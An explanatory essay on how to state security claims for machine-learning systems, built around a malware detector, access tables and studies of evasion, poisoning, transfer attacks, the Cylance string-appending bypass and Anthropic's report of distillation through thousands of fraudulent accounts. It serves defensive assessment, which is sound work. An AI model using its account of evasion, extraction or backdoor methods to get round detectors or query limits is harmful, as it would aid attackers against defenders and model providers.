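# Judging the security of machine-learning systems by who can attack them

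## What a security claim about a machine-learning system has to state

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn their behaviour from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes attacks that exploit the statistical nature of such systems. An attacker may feed a model misleading inputs, corrupt its training data, copy it, or extract private information from it. No model can be secure against every attacker, because one who can rewrite its parameters, the numbers set by training, controls its behaviour. Security therefore has meaning only relative to a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, what access they have and what resources they have. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), short for "systematization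 of knowledge", a type of survey, bases its account of the field on that premise.

### A detector that "resists 95% of attacks"

An imaginary vendor says that its Windows malware detector "resists 95% of attacks". The detector has a common design. It first compares each file with signatures, which are byte patterns that analysts have taken from known malware. A static model then uses the file's code and metadata to estimate how likely the file is to be malicious. If doubt remains, a dynamic model judges what the file does when it runs in a sandbox, a sealed test environment. The signatures and the static model are on the customer's computer, and the dynamic model is in the vendor's cloud. Commercial secrecy keeps outsiders from measuring such products layer by layer, so Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues built an open one, OBELISK, and attacked it (*Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*,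 2026).

Read charitably, the vendor's 95% is a detection rate. One configuration of OBELISK, for example, detects about 96% of malicious files and raises false alarms on about 1% of harmless ones. But nobody had altered those files to evade OBELISK, so the figure measures accuracy on ordinary malware, not resistance to attackers.

If the vendor did test altered files, the result depends on which attack the vendor used and on which target. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes one attack, a program that finds by trial and error which alterations work. The program got past one research classifier 97.7% of the time, another 74.4% of the time, and commercial antivirus products 48.3% of the time.

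The number of tries matters as much. If each altered file had a 5% chance of passing, independently of the others, an attacker with 20 tries would get at least one through with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 100 tries, the probability would be over 99%. Real tries are not independent, because some files never pass and an attacker who learns from each refusal does better than chance. But the claim still needs a query budget, which is the number of inputs an attacker can submit before the defender stops them or the money runs out. Without one, the vendor's sentence could equally describe a strong detector or a nearly useless one.

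### Four kinds of attack

"Attacks" is the vaguest word in the vendor's sentence, since it covers at least four different activities.

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. A malware author might pad the end of a file with bytes that never run, or insert a section copied from a harmless program, until the detector lets the file through.

Poisoning means altering training data so that the resulting model fails in a way the attacker wants. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, describe an attacker who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app. The attacker does not control the app and so cannot use evasion, but may be able to plant training samples that make the model more likely to misclassify it.

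Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its responses to queries. A malware author who wants to practise evading the detector in private could submit thousands of files to it, record the verdicts and train a model to reproduce them.

Attacks on the privacy of training data use a model to infer something about the examples it was trained on. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, distinguish several, including membership inference (whether a given record was in the training set), attribute inference (the missing fields of a partly known record), property inference (statistical facts about the whole set) and reconstruction of the data. A malware classifier may reveal features of the sandbox, the test environment in which its vendor generated the training data. These would interest a malware author, because some malware recognises a sandbox and does not run its harmful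 code there.

### Goal, access and capability

Security engineers sort an attacker's goals by what the attacker damages: the correctness of the system's outputs (integrity), its usefulness to others (availability), or the secrecy of the model and its data (confidentiality). Goals can also be narrower than these. For example, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a defender of a malware detector may care only about malicious files that pass as harmless, and not about harmless files flagged as malicious. The detector's vendor should probably care about availability too, because a detector that stops 95% of evasion attempts might still be overwhelmed by files that are slow to analyze. In OBELISK, a file that gets past the first two layers has to be run in the emulator that serves as its sandbox, which takes about 8.1 seconds. An attacker could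 try to overload the system with such files. Ponte and colleagues leave this attack for later work.

Access is what an attacker can read, query or alter: the model's parameters, its inputs and outputs, and its training data. Capability is the skill, time, money, computing power and equipment the attacker can use. Papernot and colleagues and the NIST taxonomy both use "capabilities" for things such as control over training data, which belongs under access. The distinction is useful because a vendor can often cut off access but has little influence over attackers' skill or resources.

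Suciu and colleagues' FAIL model divides what an attacker knows and controls into four parts: the features (the properties of a file that the model examines), the learning algorithm, the training instances, and the leverage (the features the attacker can change). The attacker's knowledge or control of each can be partial. A claim about poisoning therefore has to state what fraction of the training data the attacker can corrupt. Papernot and colleagues cite a proof that if this fraction is β, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate of ε unless β ≤ ε/(1+ε). A vendor who wants at most 10% errors in the worst case must therefore keep the attacker's share below about 9%.

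### Why white, grey and black are too coarse

Most papers reduce all this to three labels. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of the model. These definitions vary between papers. An attacker with partial knowledge of the model or its training data is grey-box in the 2025 NIST taxonomy and white-box in the 2016 survey by Papernot and colleagues.

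The grey-box category also includes attackers whose knowledge barely overlaps. Suciu and colleagues observe that a commercial malware detector can combine a publicly known architecture with proprietary data. An attacker on that product knows the architecture but must collect substitute files. If a vendor instead hides its architecture but trains on a public malware collection, the attacker has the data but must guess the architecture. Both attackers will probably train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the one they cannot inspect, and then try a transfer attack, in which they develop the attack on the surrogate and use it on the real system. Their surrogates will be wrong in different places, though, and keeping the training data secret hinders only the first attacker.

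Ponte and colleagues put numbers on a similar contrast. They gave four attackers different knowledge of OBELISK and recorded which layer stopped each attack. These are the results for the signature layer in the configuration that held up best overall:

| What the attacker knows | Usual label | Attacks stopped by signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Neither signatures nor static model | Black-box | about 75% |
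| Static model only | Grey-box | about 75% |
| Signatures only | Grey-box | about 25% |
| Signatures and static model | Grey-box | about 25% |

The figures are for the signature layer alone, and later layers caught some of what it missed. Still, the term "grey-box" covers both attackers the signatures usually stop and attackers they usually miss.

The term "black-box" also covers attackers with different levels of access. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) reviews 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorts them on four scales: whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, how much detail each answer contains, and the quality and the quantity of the data the attacker starts with. Its example of an attacker who cannot query the target is a malware author without access to the victim's detector. If the vendor sells that detector to the public, the same author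 can buy a copy and query it repeatedly.

Parts of the same product can also give an attacker different levels of access. Salem and colleagues note that a model on clients' devices gives malicious clients white-box access. Any customer who can take the software apart therefore has white-box access to the imaginary vendor's static model, but may have only black-box access to the dynamic model in the cloud.

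### The form of a complete claim

A security claim states that a named attack, by attackers with stated access and capability, succeeds no more often than a stated rate, as of a stated date. Rewritten in that form, on the pattern of the OBELISK experiments, the vendor's slogan might read:

> As of September 2026, padding and section injection got at most 5% of 700 working malware files past the detector, which was set to flag 1% of harmless files. The attacker had the signatures and the static model but not the decision thresholds, and could not query the cloud layer. The attacker used a public attack library, one workstation and up to 500 queries per file against a local copy.

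The 5% figure is invented, but the rest of the claim follows the test that Ponte and colleagues ran. The claim makes poor advertising, but a customer can check it and a rival can refute it. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a defence is either impossible or trivial to refute. The stated limits also protect the vendor. If someone defeats the detector by attacking the cloud layer, customers learn something important, but the claim still holds because it didn't cover such attacks.

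A security claim also has to state the false-alarm rate, the unit of measurement and the date, which are easy to leave out. The false-alarm rate matters because a detector that flags every file resists every attack. The unit matters because a rate per file differs from a rate per attempt. Ponte and colleagues count a file as lost if any attack in their set gets it through, which is the count that matters to a victim. The date matters because a new attack tool could make the claim obsolete even if the detector stays the same. Ponte and colleagues attacked only the signatures and the static model because they found no stable public tools for attacking the dynamic one, so they expect their figures to be optimistic.

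Claims about privacy need a baseline as well. Salem and colleagues define an attacker's advantage as (P − G)/(1 − G), where P is the attacker's rate of correct guesses and G is the rate the attacker would reach without the model. An attack that guesses membership correctly 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.2 if half the candidate records were in the training set, but an advantage of 0 if 60% of them were.

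*Signature Knowledge Shielding* (2026), a proposal for protecting antivirus signatures, is a good model for the half of a claim that describes the attacker. Its attacker knows the design and the matching procedure but cannot read the signature library or change the scanner's decision logic. The attacker can submit a limited number of queries with modified files, see whether the scanner flags them, keep a history and adapt. The paper also states that its claim covers static signatures and not detection by behaviour.

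### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

That threat model makes the design public and keeps one thing secret, which is standard practice in cryptography. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set the rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy captures it. *Sitatapatra* (2019) states the principle more specifically, saying that a system should remain secure if everything about it except the value of a key becomes public. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and set two conditions for anything a defender wants to keep secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily after a leak, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract any information about it.

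A cipher's key can be kept secret and easily replaced, whereas no part of a trained model obviously meets both conditions. The parameters are the natural candidate, but *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) points out that designers build models primarily to be accurate, which makes them even harder to secure against an attacker who chooses the queries. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) adds that, without any queries, an insider can leak the model and anyone holding a device that runs it may reverse-engineer the software. Replacing a model is also less effective than replacing a key, which makes the old key useless. Attacks developed on one model often work on another, so a retrained detector may miss the same files that evaded its predecessor.

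The signature list comes closer, since a vendor can replace signatures by editing byte patterns. It still falls short because an attacker can extract the signatures by deleting or masking parts of a detected file and seeing when the alarm stops. Many vendors rely on secret training data, which is hard to replace once it leaks.

Several researchers have tried to add the secret key that machine-learning systems lack. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, add a secret block to a classifier and assume the attacker knows the architecture and the training data. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) scrambles each image with a key before the model sees it, but the defender can change the key only by retraining the model, so such a key does poorly on the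 replacement test. *Sitatapatra* embeds keys in the network itself. It suggests a separate key for each bank that buys a security camera, but concedes that a key for every cheap mass-market unit would be impractical.

### Which attacker to assume

Researchers still disagree about whether to assess a system against the strongest conceivable attacker or against attackers who exist. If little about a model will reliably stay secret, it seems an assessor should assume an attacker who knows everything. Carlini and colleagues take that view because a defence that survives such an attacker also survives weaker ones, and they see no justification for studying attackers unaware of the defence. Suciu and colleagues had warned a year earlier that overestimating attackers gives an inaccurate picture of the threat to real applications. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence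 Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners and concluded that research is often "too generous with the attacker". They want the analysis to include cost, since attackers act only when the benefit exceeds it. A security claim can be complete under either approach, provided that it names the attacker.

### The order of an assessment

The steps depend on one another, so the order matters.

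1. Write the claim out in full, with the success rate left blank.
2. Establish what access outsiders have, layer by layer, including what they can buy or take apart.
3. Put every secret through the two tests, and treat any that fails as known to the attacker.
4. Rate what the attack costs in skill, time, money and equipment.
5. Estimate how many actors have both the access and the means.
6. If there are too many, decide whether a hardened model (one trained to resist evasion, usually at some cost in ordinary accuracy) is worth its price.
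7. Test the system, and check how far the test conditions match those in which it will run.
8. Fill in the rate and the date, and claim nothing wider than the test covered.

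## Finding out what access outsiders have

An assessor can record who has access to what in a table. The rows are groups of people: the public, customers, suppliers, staff and intruders. The first four columns are the training data, the parameters, the inputs and the outputs. Each cell in these columns shows whether the group can read the item, write to it (add to it or change it), both, or neither. The last column shows the number of queries the group can make.

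A little evidence from practice supports starting with groups of people rather than a list of attacks. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), practitioners at a smaller firm rated three threat-modelling methods. They gave slightly higher scores to the two that explicitly consider who the attackers might be, possibly for that reason.

### The table for the malware detector

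The imaginary vendor runs signatures and a static model on customers' computers and a dynamic model in its own cloud. Suppose that it also sells licences to anyone, invites customers to report files that the detector misjudged, buys malware samples from other firms, and lets each licence send 200 files a day to the cloud. If signatures count as parameters, the table looks like this:

| Group | Training data | Parameters | Inputs | Outputs | Queries |
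|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | write | none | write | none | none with a visible answer |
| Customers | write | local: read; cloud: none | write | read | local: unlimited; cloud: 200 a day per licence |
| Suppliers of samples | read and write, own samples only | none | write | none | none with a visible answer |
| Staff | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write | unlimited |
| Intruders in the vendor's network | up to read, write | up to read, write | up to read, write | up to read, write | up to unlimited |

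"Write" under inputs means someone can choose a file for the detector to examine. Anyone can do that by emailing a file to a customer, although the sender does not see the verdict.

The vendor can keep its training data secret and still be open to poisoning. The public and customers can add to the training set without being able to read it, because the vendor collects malware it finds in circulation and customers send in more. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for security reviews, gives the example of an attacker who submits antivirus software as malware so that a model learns to block it.

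Customers could also alter the static model on their own computers, but this would weaken only their own protection, so the table gives them read access. The intruders' row copies the staff row because an intruder who takes over a staff account inherits its rights. Few intruders may have the skill to steal a model's parameters this way, but this limits their capability rather than the access the account gives.

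No single person at the vendor is likely to know all of this, so Marshall and colleagues list questions an assessor can ask the people who know parts of it. Who can contribute to the training data, and do customers supply any of it directly? Does the model return raw confidence scores? Which customers and partners can call it, and how quickly can the vendor cut them off?

A buyer usually has to rely on what the vendor publishes. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding a security section to model cards, the short documents that describe a model and its performance. The section would include how many people have access, at what level, and how many queries they can send in a given time. A vendor that published this would give its customers much of the information they need to fill in the table.

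### Dividing the columns more finely

Five columns are enough for a first draft, but each combines kinds of access that allow different attacks. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, define eleven access classes, which fit under the columns as follows:

| Column | Access classes |
|---|---|
| Training data | raw data; the processed training set; its labels; validation data; surrogate data (a similar dataset from elsewhere) |
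| Parameters | the model; the whole pipeline, including data, algorithm and settings |
| Inputs | sensor data (control over what a camera or other sensor records) |
| Outputs and queries | seeing predictions; sending queries and getting scores; sending queries and getting only decisions |

An attacker can learn more from the malware detector's scores than from its decisions alone. Suppose a change to a file lowers the model's estimated probability that the file is malicious from 99% to 90%. An attacker who sees the scores knows that the change helped, while one who sees only "malicious" both times learns much less and will probably need more queries. Evasion is still possible when the scores are hidden, since Bitton and colleagues also describe methods that use only decisions.

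An outsider may also be able to see predictions without being able to choose queries. For example, a person who can read the detector's alerts about other people's files learns something about the model but cannot test a file of their own.

Surrogate data should have its own entry because the vendor cannot withhold it. Anyone can collect malware and harmless programs, so the public has read access to data that resembles the training set. How useful this is to an attacker depends on the attack.

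Bitton and colleagues keep a separate list for what an attacker knows. If a company uses a public model, an attacker may know exactly which one without having any access to the company's servers.

They also showed eight experts pairs of access types and asked which was harder to obtain. The experts agreed fairly closely, with a score of 0.75 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. They rated the deployed model file as the hardest to get, and surrogate data and sensor data as easy. Black-box evasion and model extraction ranked near the top in the resulting severity scores because they need so little access. Poisoning ranked relatively low because the attacker must be able to write to the training set.

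These ratings suit a model that stays on a company's own servers, but not the malware detector, whose static model is delivered to every customer and which learns from files that strangers release. An assessor can use the eleven classes for any system, but should work out how hard each is to obtain for that system.

### What practitioners say they allow

Grosse and colleagues recruited 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 and asked each what third parties could access in one AI project. 32.8% let third parties send queries and see outputs, 25.1% gave no access, and 7.4% accepted queries but showed no outputs. Another 25.1% did not answer all the relevant questions. No other combination of access reached 3%.

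The conditions for white-box evasion, which are access to the parameters and the ability to submit inputs, held for 4.1% of systems. The conditions for black-box evasion held for 34.6%. Someone could attempt the corresponding attack on these systems, but nobody tested whether it would succeed.

Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that respondents allow with the number that published attacks need:

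| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Black-box evasion papers that need this many | Model extraction papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Respondents who allow queries tend to allow either very few or an unlimited number, while most researchers design attacks for the range in between. Grosse and colleagues consider this a mismatch between research and practice.

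The mismatch is probably less serious than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on every system with a higher limit or none. According to the table, about 24% of respondents allow at least 1,000 queries and about 29% allow at least 100, so reducing an attack from 1,000 queries to 100 would make it work on few extra systems. Reducing it to a handful could add as much as another 15.5% of the sample.

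As with the malware detector, outsiders who can't read the training data may still be able to change it. Third parties had no access to the training data of 71.6% of respondents. But only 47.1% of that group said they used no data from public sources, and 10% took more than three-quarters of their data from such sources. An attacker might be able to alter this public data at its source without seeing the finished set.

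The survey has several weaknesses. Respondents described their own systems and could report only the access they knew about. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media, online communities and personal contacts. Most respondents worked for companies based in Europe or North America, and only 201 answered every question. Grosse and colleagues give a margin of error of about 6%, but that figure assumes a random sample.

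The questionnaire's definition of "third party" is a bigger problem for the vendor of a malware detector. It grouped clients with employees, as people within the company, and asked about third parties separately. A firm that ships its model to paying customers could reasonably have answered that the model was "under access control". The 4.1% figure may therefore leave out many systems that customers have white-box access to.

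The survey also predates most firms' use of hosted language models, which run on the provider's servers, and the researchers excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. No later survey seems to have repeated the questions about access. The questionnaire in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) covers experience and attitudes instead, such as how relevant people think security is to machine learning.

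Grosse and colleagues' figures are good evidence that access varies widely between systems, but an assessor shouldn't use them to fill a blank cell. The researchers found no correlation between the access a project gave and its respondent's knowledge of AI security, and suggest that business models may be one factor instead. If so, an assessor should read the sales contracts as well as the security policy.

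### Software that customers can take apart

Even if a vendor encrypts the model it ships, "none" may be the wrong entry for customers under parameters. Cylance encrypted the neural network that its antivirus product used to classify files. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber took the product apart.

The researchers found the model file inside the product. They could use it without decrypting it by writing a small program that called the product's own scoring code, which let them score any file offline as often as they liked. The product's detailed log also gave numerical scores. They studied how the model worked and found that it gave great weight to certain strings of text from a harmless program. When they appended those strings to a sample of 384 malicious files, close to 90% got past the detector. The researchers wrote that they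 were not AI experts.

The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that the bypass worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested, compared with 50% in Cylance's internal tests. It describes the attacker's effort as low in either case. SC Media reported that Cylance disputed the researchers' description of the method as a "universal bypass". The company released a patch three days after the disclosure and said it had fully fixed the problem. In September, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition.

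The researchers had to reverse-engineer the product, but an attacker who wanted to reuse their method needed only the list of strings. This means one customer with read access can give the public a working attack. For a product on general sale, an assessor should ask what the most skilled customer could find and publish, not just what a typical customer would notice.

The CERT Coordination Center expects the same method to reveal exploitable features in other security products that use machine learning. It bases this on the similarity between Cylance's model and other neural networks that people have fooled, not on tests of other products. The work may also have become easier since 2019. Elze (2026), in *The Defensive Stack is Exposed*, argues that language models are already useful for systematically reverse-engineering defensive products.

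### Public models underneath private ones

Many organisations build on a model that someone else trained. Among Grosse and colleagues' respondents, 48.1% said they fine-tuned third-party models, which means training them further on other data. Some of these base models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters.

Suppose the detector's vendor fine-tunes an open-weight model and keeps the result in its cloud. An attacker can download the base model and use it as the surrogate for a transfer attack on the private version. Recording the public's access to the finished parameters as "none" is correct, but it leaves out this important access to the base model. Marshall and colleagues point out that when an attacker can probe offline like this, the defender may see no suspicious traffic. The vendor has to test whether the attack still works after fine-tuning.

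Hosted models create a similar problem even though outsiders can't read their parameters. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, notes that many applications rely on the same hosted models and so have the same vulnerabilities. An application's query limit doesn't stop an attacker from finding weaknesses by querying the underlying model directly and then using them against the application.

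The supplier of a base model also has write access to its parameters. A malicious supplier could plant a backdoor, an input pattern that reliably triggers an output the supplier chooses. The supplier can do this without touching the victim's training data. Of the 32 backdoor papers that Grosse and colleagues considered, 12 assume the victim fine-tunes an outside model.

The simplest correction is to split the parameters column into one for the base model and one for the fine-tuned version. For the base model, the supplier has write access, and the public has read access if the model is open-weight. For the fine-tuned version, both entries may be "none".

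### Storage and the machines around the model

An assessor who works only from policy documents will record the access the organisation meant to give. If an administrator accidentally leaves a folder of training data open to the internet, the public's entry for training data changes from "none" to "read" or even "write", but the policy stays the same. Marshall and colleagues therefore include the stores of training data and the systems that host them in the threat model. The assessor should check the actual permissions on each store and try to open it from an outside computer without a password.

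A supplier's mistakes can also give outsiders access. Marshall and colleagues describe a company that trains its models on oil-price data from a well-known, trusted website. An attacker who breaks into the website can alter the company's training data without breaking into the company's own systems. The assessor should ask whether each data supplier would notice a break-in and has a way to tell its customers.

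The intruders' row is the hardest to fill in, because an intruder may use one machine to reach another. Copying the staff row gives the worst case. Bitton and colleagues offer a more precise method, which extends MulVAL, an existing tool that uses facts about a network to work out what an intruder could reach. Under one of its rules, an attacker can run code on a machine if the machine runs a program with a flaw that outsiders can exploit to gain privileges, and the attacker can reach that program over the network.

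Bitton and colleagues add facts about machine learning, such as which machine stores a training set and which model learns from it, and rules about how data spreads. In a computing cluster, for example, raw data on the gateway machine also counts as present on the worker machines, so an intruder might need to break into only one worker to read it. The tool can show the vendor which flaws lead to which cells of the table, but someone has to keep its facts and rules up to date.

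### Limits per account

The last column of the table is easy to get wrong because vendors usually set limits per account, and an attacker can open more than one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic says the laboratories did this for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is a common and legitimate technique, but here it served as a form of model extraction.

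| Laboratory | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | over 13 million |

These are Anthropic's own figures about its competitors, and Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories "with high confidence" from evidence such as internet addresses and the data attached to requests. It also uses the statement to argue for export controls on advanced chips, so it has an interest in how readers see the episode. The account and exchange counts are probably more reliable than the conclusions about who was responsible, because Anthropic could take the counts from its own records.

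If the counts are right, the average account made fewer than 700 exchanges. If traffic had been spread evenly at that rate, a limit of 1,000 exchanges per account would have had little effect. But Anthropic says that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, an average of several thousand each, so the traffic was uneven. A strict limit might have forced Moonshot to open more accounts, but would not necessarily have stopped it.

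Closing accounts had limited effect too. Anthropic says the laboratories bought access from proxy services, which resell it through large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic did not sell access to Claude in China, so an access table based on its sales policy would have shown no access of any kind for these laboratories.

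The numbers are also relevant to the complaint that researchers assume too many queries. MiniMax's alleged total is more than 130 times the 100,000 queries at which the highest range in Grosse and colleagues' comparison begins. Copying a large language model's abilities is a much bigger task than evading a classifier, so the total is of little use in predicting what the malware detector will face. But it shows that the limit in a provider's terms may not stop a determined attacker.

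Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by patterns across accounts, such as synchronised timing, shared payment methods and huge numbers of similar prompts. Any one of those prompts could look harmless. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but by then millions of exchanges had already taken place.

The detector's vendor should therefore enter the total number of queries one attacker could make, across all the accounts they can open, before the vendor notices and stops them. If each licence allows 200 files a day, an attacker with 50 trial licences could send 10,000 files a day to the cloud. If the vendor took a week to link the licences to one attacker, the query budget would be 70,000.

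## How much protection secret training data gives

In the access table for the malware detector, no outsider can read the vendor's whole training set. The vendor might want to base a security claim on that fact, with an argument like this:

1. A strong attack on a model requires its training data or a close substitute.
2. Few actors have the data or could assemble a close substitute.
3. Therefore few actors can carry out a strong attack.

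An attacker can be strong without having the training data. The researchers who got malicious files past Cylance's detector worked from the installed product and needed none of the files that Cylance had trained it on. Common definitions make it easy to assume that a strong attacker needs the data, because they pair strength with possession of it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as having a copy of the training data and a black-box attacker as not knowing what data the developer used.

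An attacker who can read a model's parameters can therefore do without its training data. Every customer of the imaginary vendor has the static model, so keeping its training data secret does not protect it. It is less clear whether secrecy protects the cloud model, because an attacker has to build a surrogate for it, and the surrogate's quality may depend on the data used to train it.

### How a transfer attack works

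An attacker who cannot inspect the victim's model, and perhaps cannot query it either, goes through four steps:

1. Collect and label examples of the kind of input that the victim model handles.
2. Train a surrogate model on them.
3. Alter an input until the surrogate gets it wrong. The attacker can read the surrogate's parameters, and so can calculate which small changes increase its error the most.
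4. Send the altered input to the victim model, in the hope that it makes the same mistake.

Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, write S for the surrogate, V for the victim and x for an input whose correct label is y. The attacker alters x to get x̃, and the attack succeeds if V(x̃) ≠ y. No feature of the input may change by more than a small limit ε (‖x̃ − x‖∞ ≤ ε). For an image, the features are the pixel values.

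Two models can make the same mistake even if their developers never shared data. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports that the gradients of a surrogate and its target are correlated, so changes that increase one model's error tend to increase the other's. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov suggest that models share mistakes because many learning methods rely on the same general statistical properties of the data. If they are right, an attacker needs data with those properties, but not necessarily the victim's own data.

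Most early research could not test how much protection secret training data gives. Richards and colleagues point out that transfer studies usually gave the surrogate exactly the same training data and list of classes (the labels the model can assign) as the victim. They consider this unrealistic, because companies often publish the type of model they use but rarely share their labelled data.

### Varying how much data the attacker shares

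Richards and colleagues therefore varied how much the surrogate's and victim's training data overlapped. They trained each model on half of an image collection, so the two could share anywhere from none to all of their images while both training sets stayed the same size. They varied the shared classes in the same way. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, each model learned 50 classes, and the two models shared anywhere from very few to all of them. The researchers tested all 25 combinations of five levels of shared data and five levels of shared classes, running each combination five times with new models.

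The attacker in these experiments could not query the victim and had only one chance, on the assumption that a failed campaign would alert the defender. Richards and colleagues measured success as the fall in the victim's accuracy once the attacker had altered the test images. They then calculated how closely success followed each kind of overlap, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Image collection | Correlation of success with shared data | Correlation of success with shared classes |
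|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.22 |

On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, attackers who shared more data with the victim did better, which is consistent with the vendor's argument. On CIFAR-10, they tended to do worse. Richards and colleagues describe the pattern as dependent on the dataset and have no explanation for the difference. A vendor therefore cannot assume that keeping training data secret will protect one product as much as it protected another.

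Even the high correlations don't show that keeping training data secret gives the vendor much protection. A correlation of 0.82 means that an attack's success rises fairly consistently with the amount of shared data, but it doesn't measure how much success rises. An attacker with none of the victim's data could lose 30 percentage points of success or only three, and the correlation could be the same.

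Secrecy also made the results of attacks harder to predict. On both CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, attack success varied more between runs when the models had few classes in common. In one Mini-ImageNet setting, with half the classes and three-quarters of the data shared, attacks succeeded 35% of the time, more than in any neighbouring setting. This uncertainty may deter an attacker who has only one chance and must plan for a bad run. It probably matters much less to a malware author who can release a thousand altered files and needs only a few to get through.

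The malware detector gets no protection from secret classes, because it has only two, malicious and harmless, and every attacker knows them. Secret classes could matter for a model that sorts malware into families, because antivirus products use very different family lists, which change constantly.

### A lower bound on the attacker's success

An ordinary attack causes whichever error is easiest to produce, such as making one breed of dog look like another. If the victim model has no class for the second breed, the attack may fail. Richards and colleagues designed a masked attack to avoid this. It hides a random selection of the surrogate's classes while calculating each change and averages the results over 100 such selections, so that the final alteration does not rely on any single class.

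On both Mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-100, the masked attack succeeded more often when more data was shared, but the number of shared classes made almost no difference. An assessor can therefore test only the attacker's worst case, with few shared classes and no shared data, and treat the result as a lower bound on the attacker's success. This takes less than a twentieth of the work of testing every combination.

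A lower bound is more useful for refuting a security claim than for supporting one. If the masked attack succeeds 20% of the time without any of the vendor's data, the vendor cannot say that secrecy keeps attackers' success rate below 20%. If it succeeds only 2% of the time, a different attack might still do much better. The researchers observed the bound on a few image collections, and nobody has proved that it holds in general.

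### When hardening hurt the defender

Richards and colleagues repeated the experiment with models hardened by adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training data so that a model learns to classify them correctly. On Mini-ImageNet, the hardened victims were up to 5.9 percentage points less accurate under attack than ordinary ones. This loss of accuracy grew as the two models shared fewer classes, but the amount of shared data made almost no difference.

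The researchers' explanation is that adversarial training overfits. Defenders can generate attacks only from their own data and classes, and a surrogate with other classes produces alterations that the hardened model wasn't trained on. This is plausible, but the researchers hardened the surrogates as well as the victims, so part of the loss may come from the attackers' surrogates being better. The hardened victims were also less accurate to begin with, so they had less accuracy to lose.

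Given this finding, testing a hardened model only with attacks built from its own training data may overstate how well the model resists attackers who don't have that data.

### How far the image results carry over

Several choices in the experiment favoured the attacker. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3, which is almost a third of its range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Researchers commonly allow about a tenth as much on colour images. The surrogate and the victim also had the same architecture. Even when they shared no training data, their images came from two halves of the same collection and were labelled the same way. A real attacker would have to collect images elsewhere and might label them differently. These choices suggest that secrecy could protect a model more in practice than it did here.

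The images were small, at most 84 pixels square in the main experiments. Richards and colleagues also ran a check on the much larger ImageNet collection, but had the resources for only one run per setting, with at most a tenth of the classes shared. They did not test software. A malware author cannot shift every byte of a program slightly and expect it to run, so these figures are little help in estimating the size of the effect on a malware detector.

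### What an attacker on a real detector lost

Šrndić and Laskov had studied a closer case by attacking PDFrate, a working online service that estimates how likely a PDF file is to be malicious. One of its models used a public training set of 10,000 files, so they could simulate attackers with and without that data. The attacker without the training set used a substitute of the same size, with malicious files from the virus-scanning site VirusTotal and harmless ones from web searches.

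Both attackers could read 135 of the service's 202 features and change 68 of them. They started with 100 malicious files, nearly all of which PDFrate scored at 100%, and worked offline, without any feedback from the service. The table shows the median score after each attack, where a lower score is better for the attacker:

| Attack | With stand-in data | With the real training data |
|---|---|---|
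| Imitating harmless files; type of classifier known | 37% | 28% |
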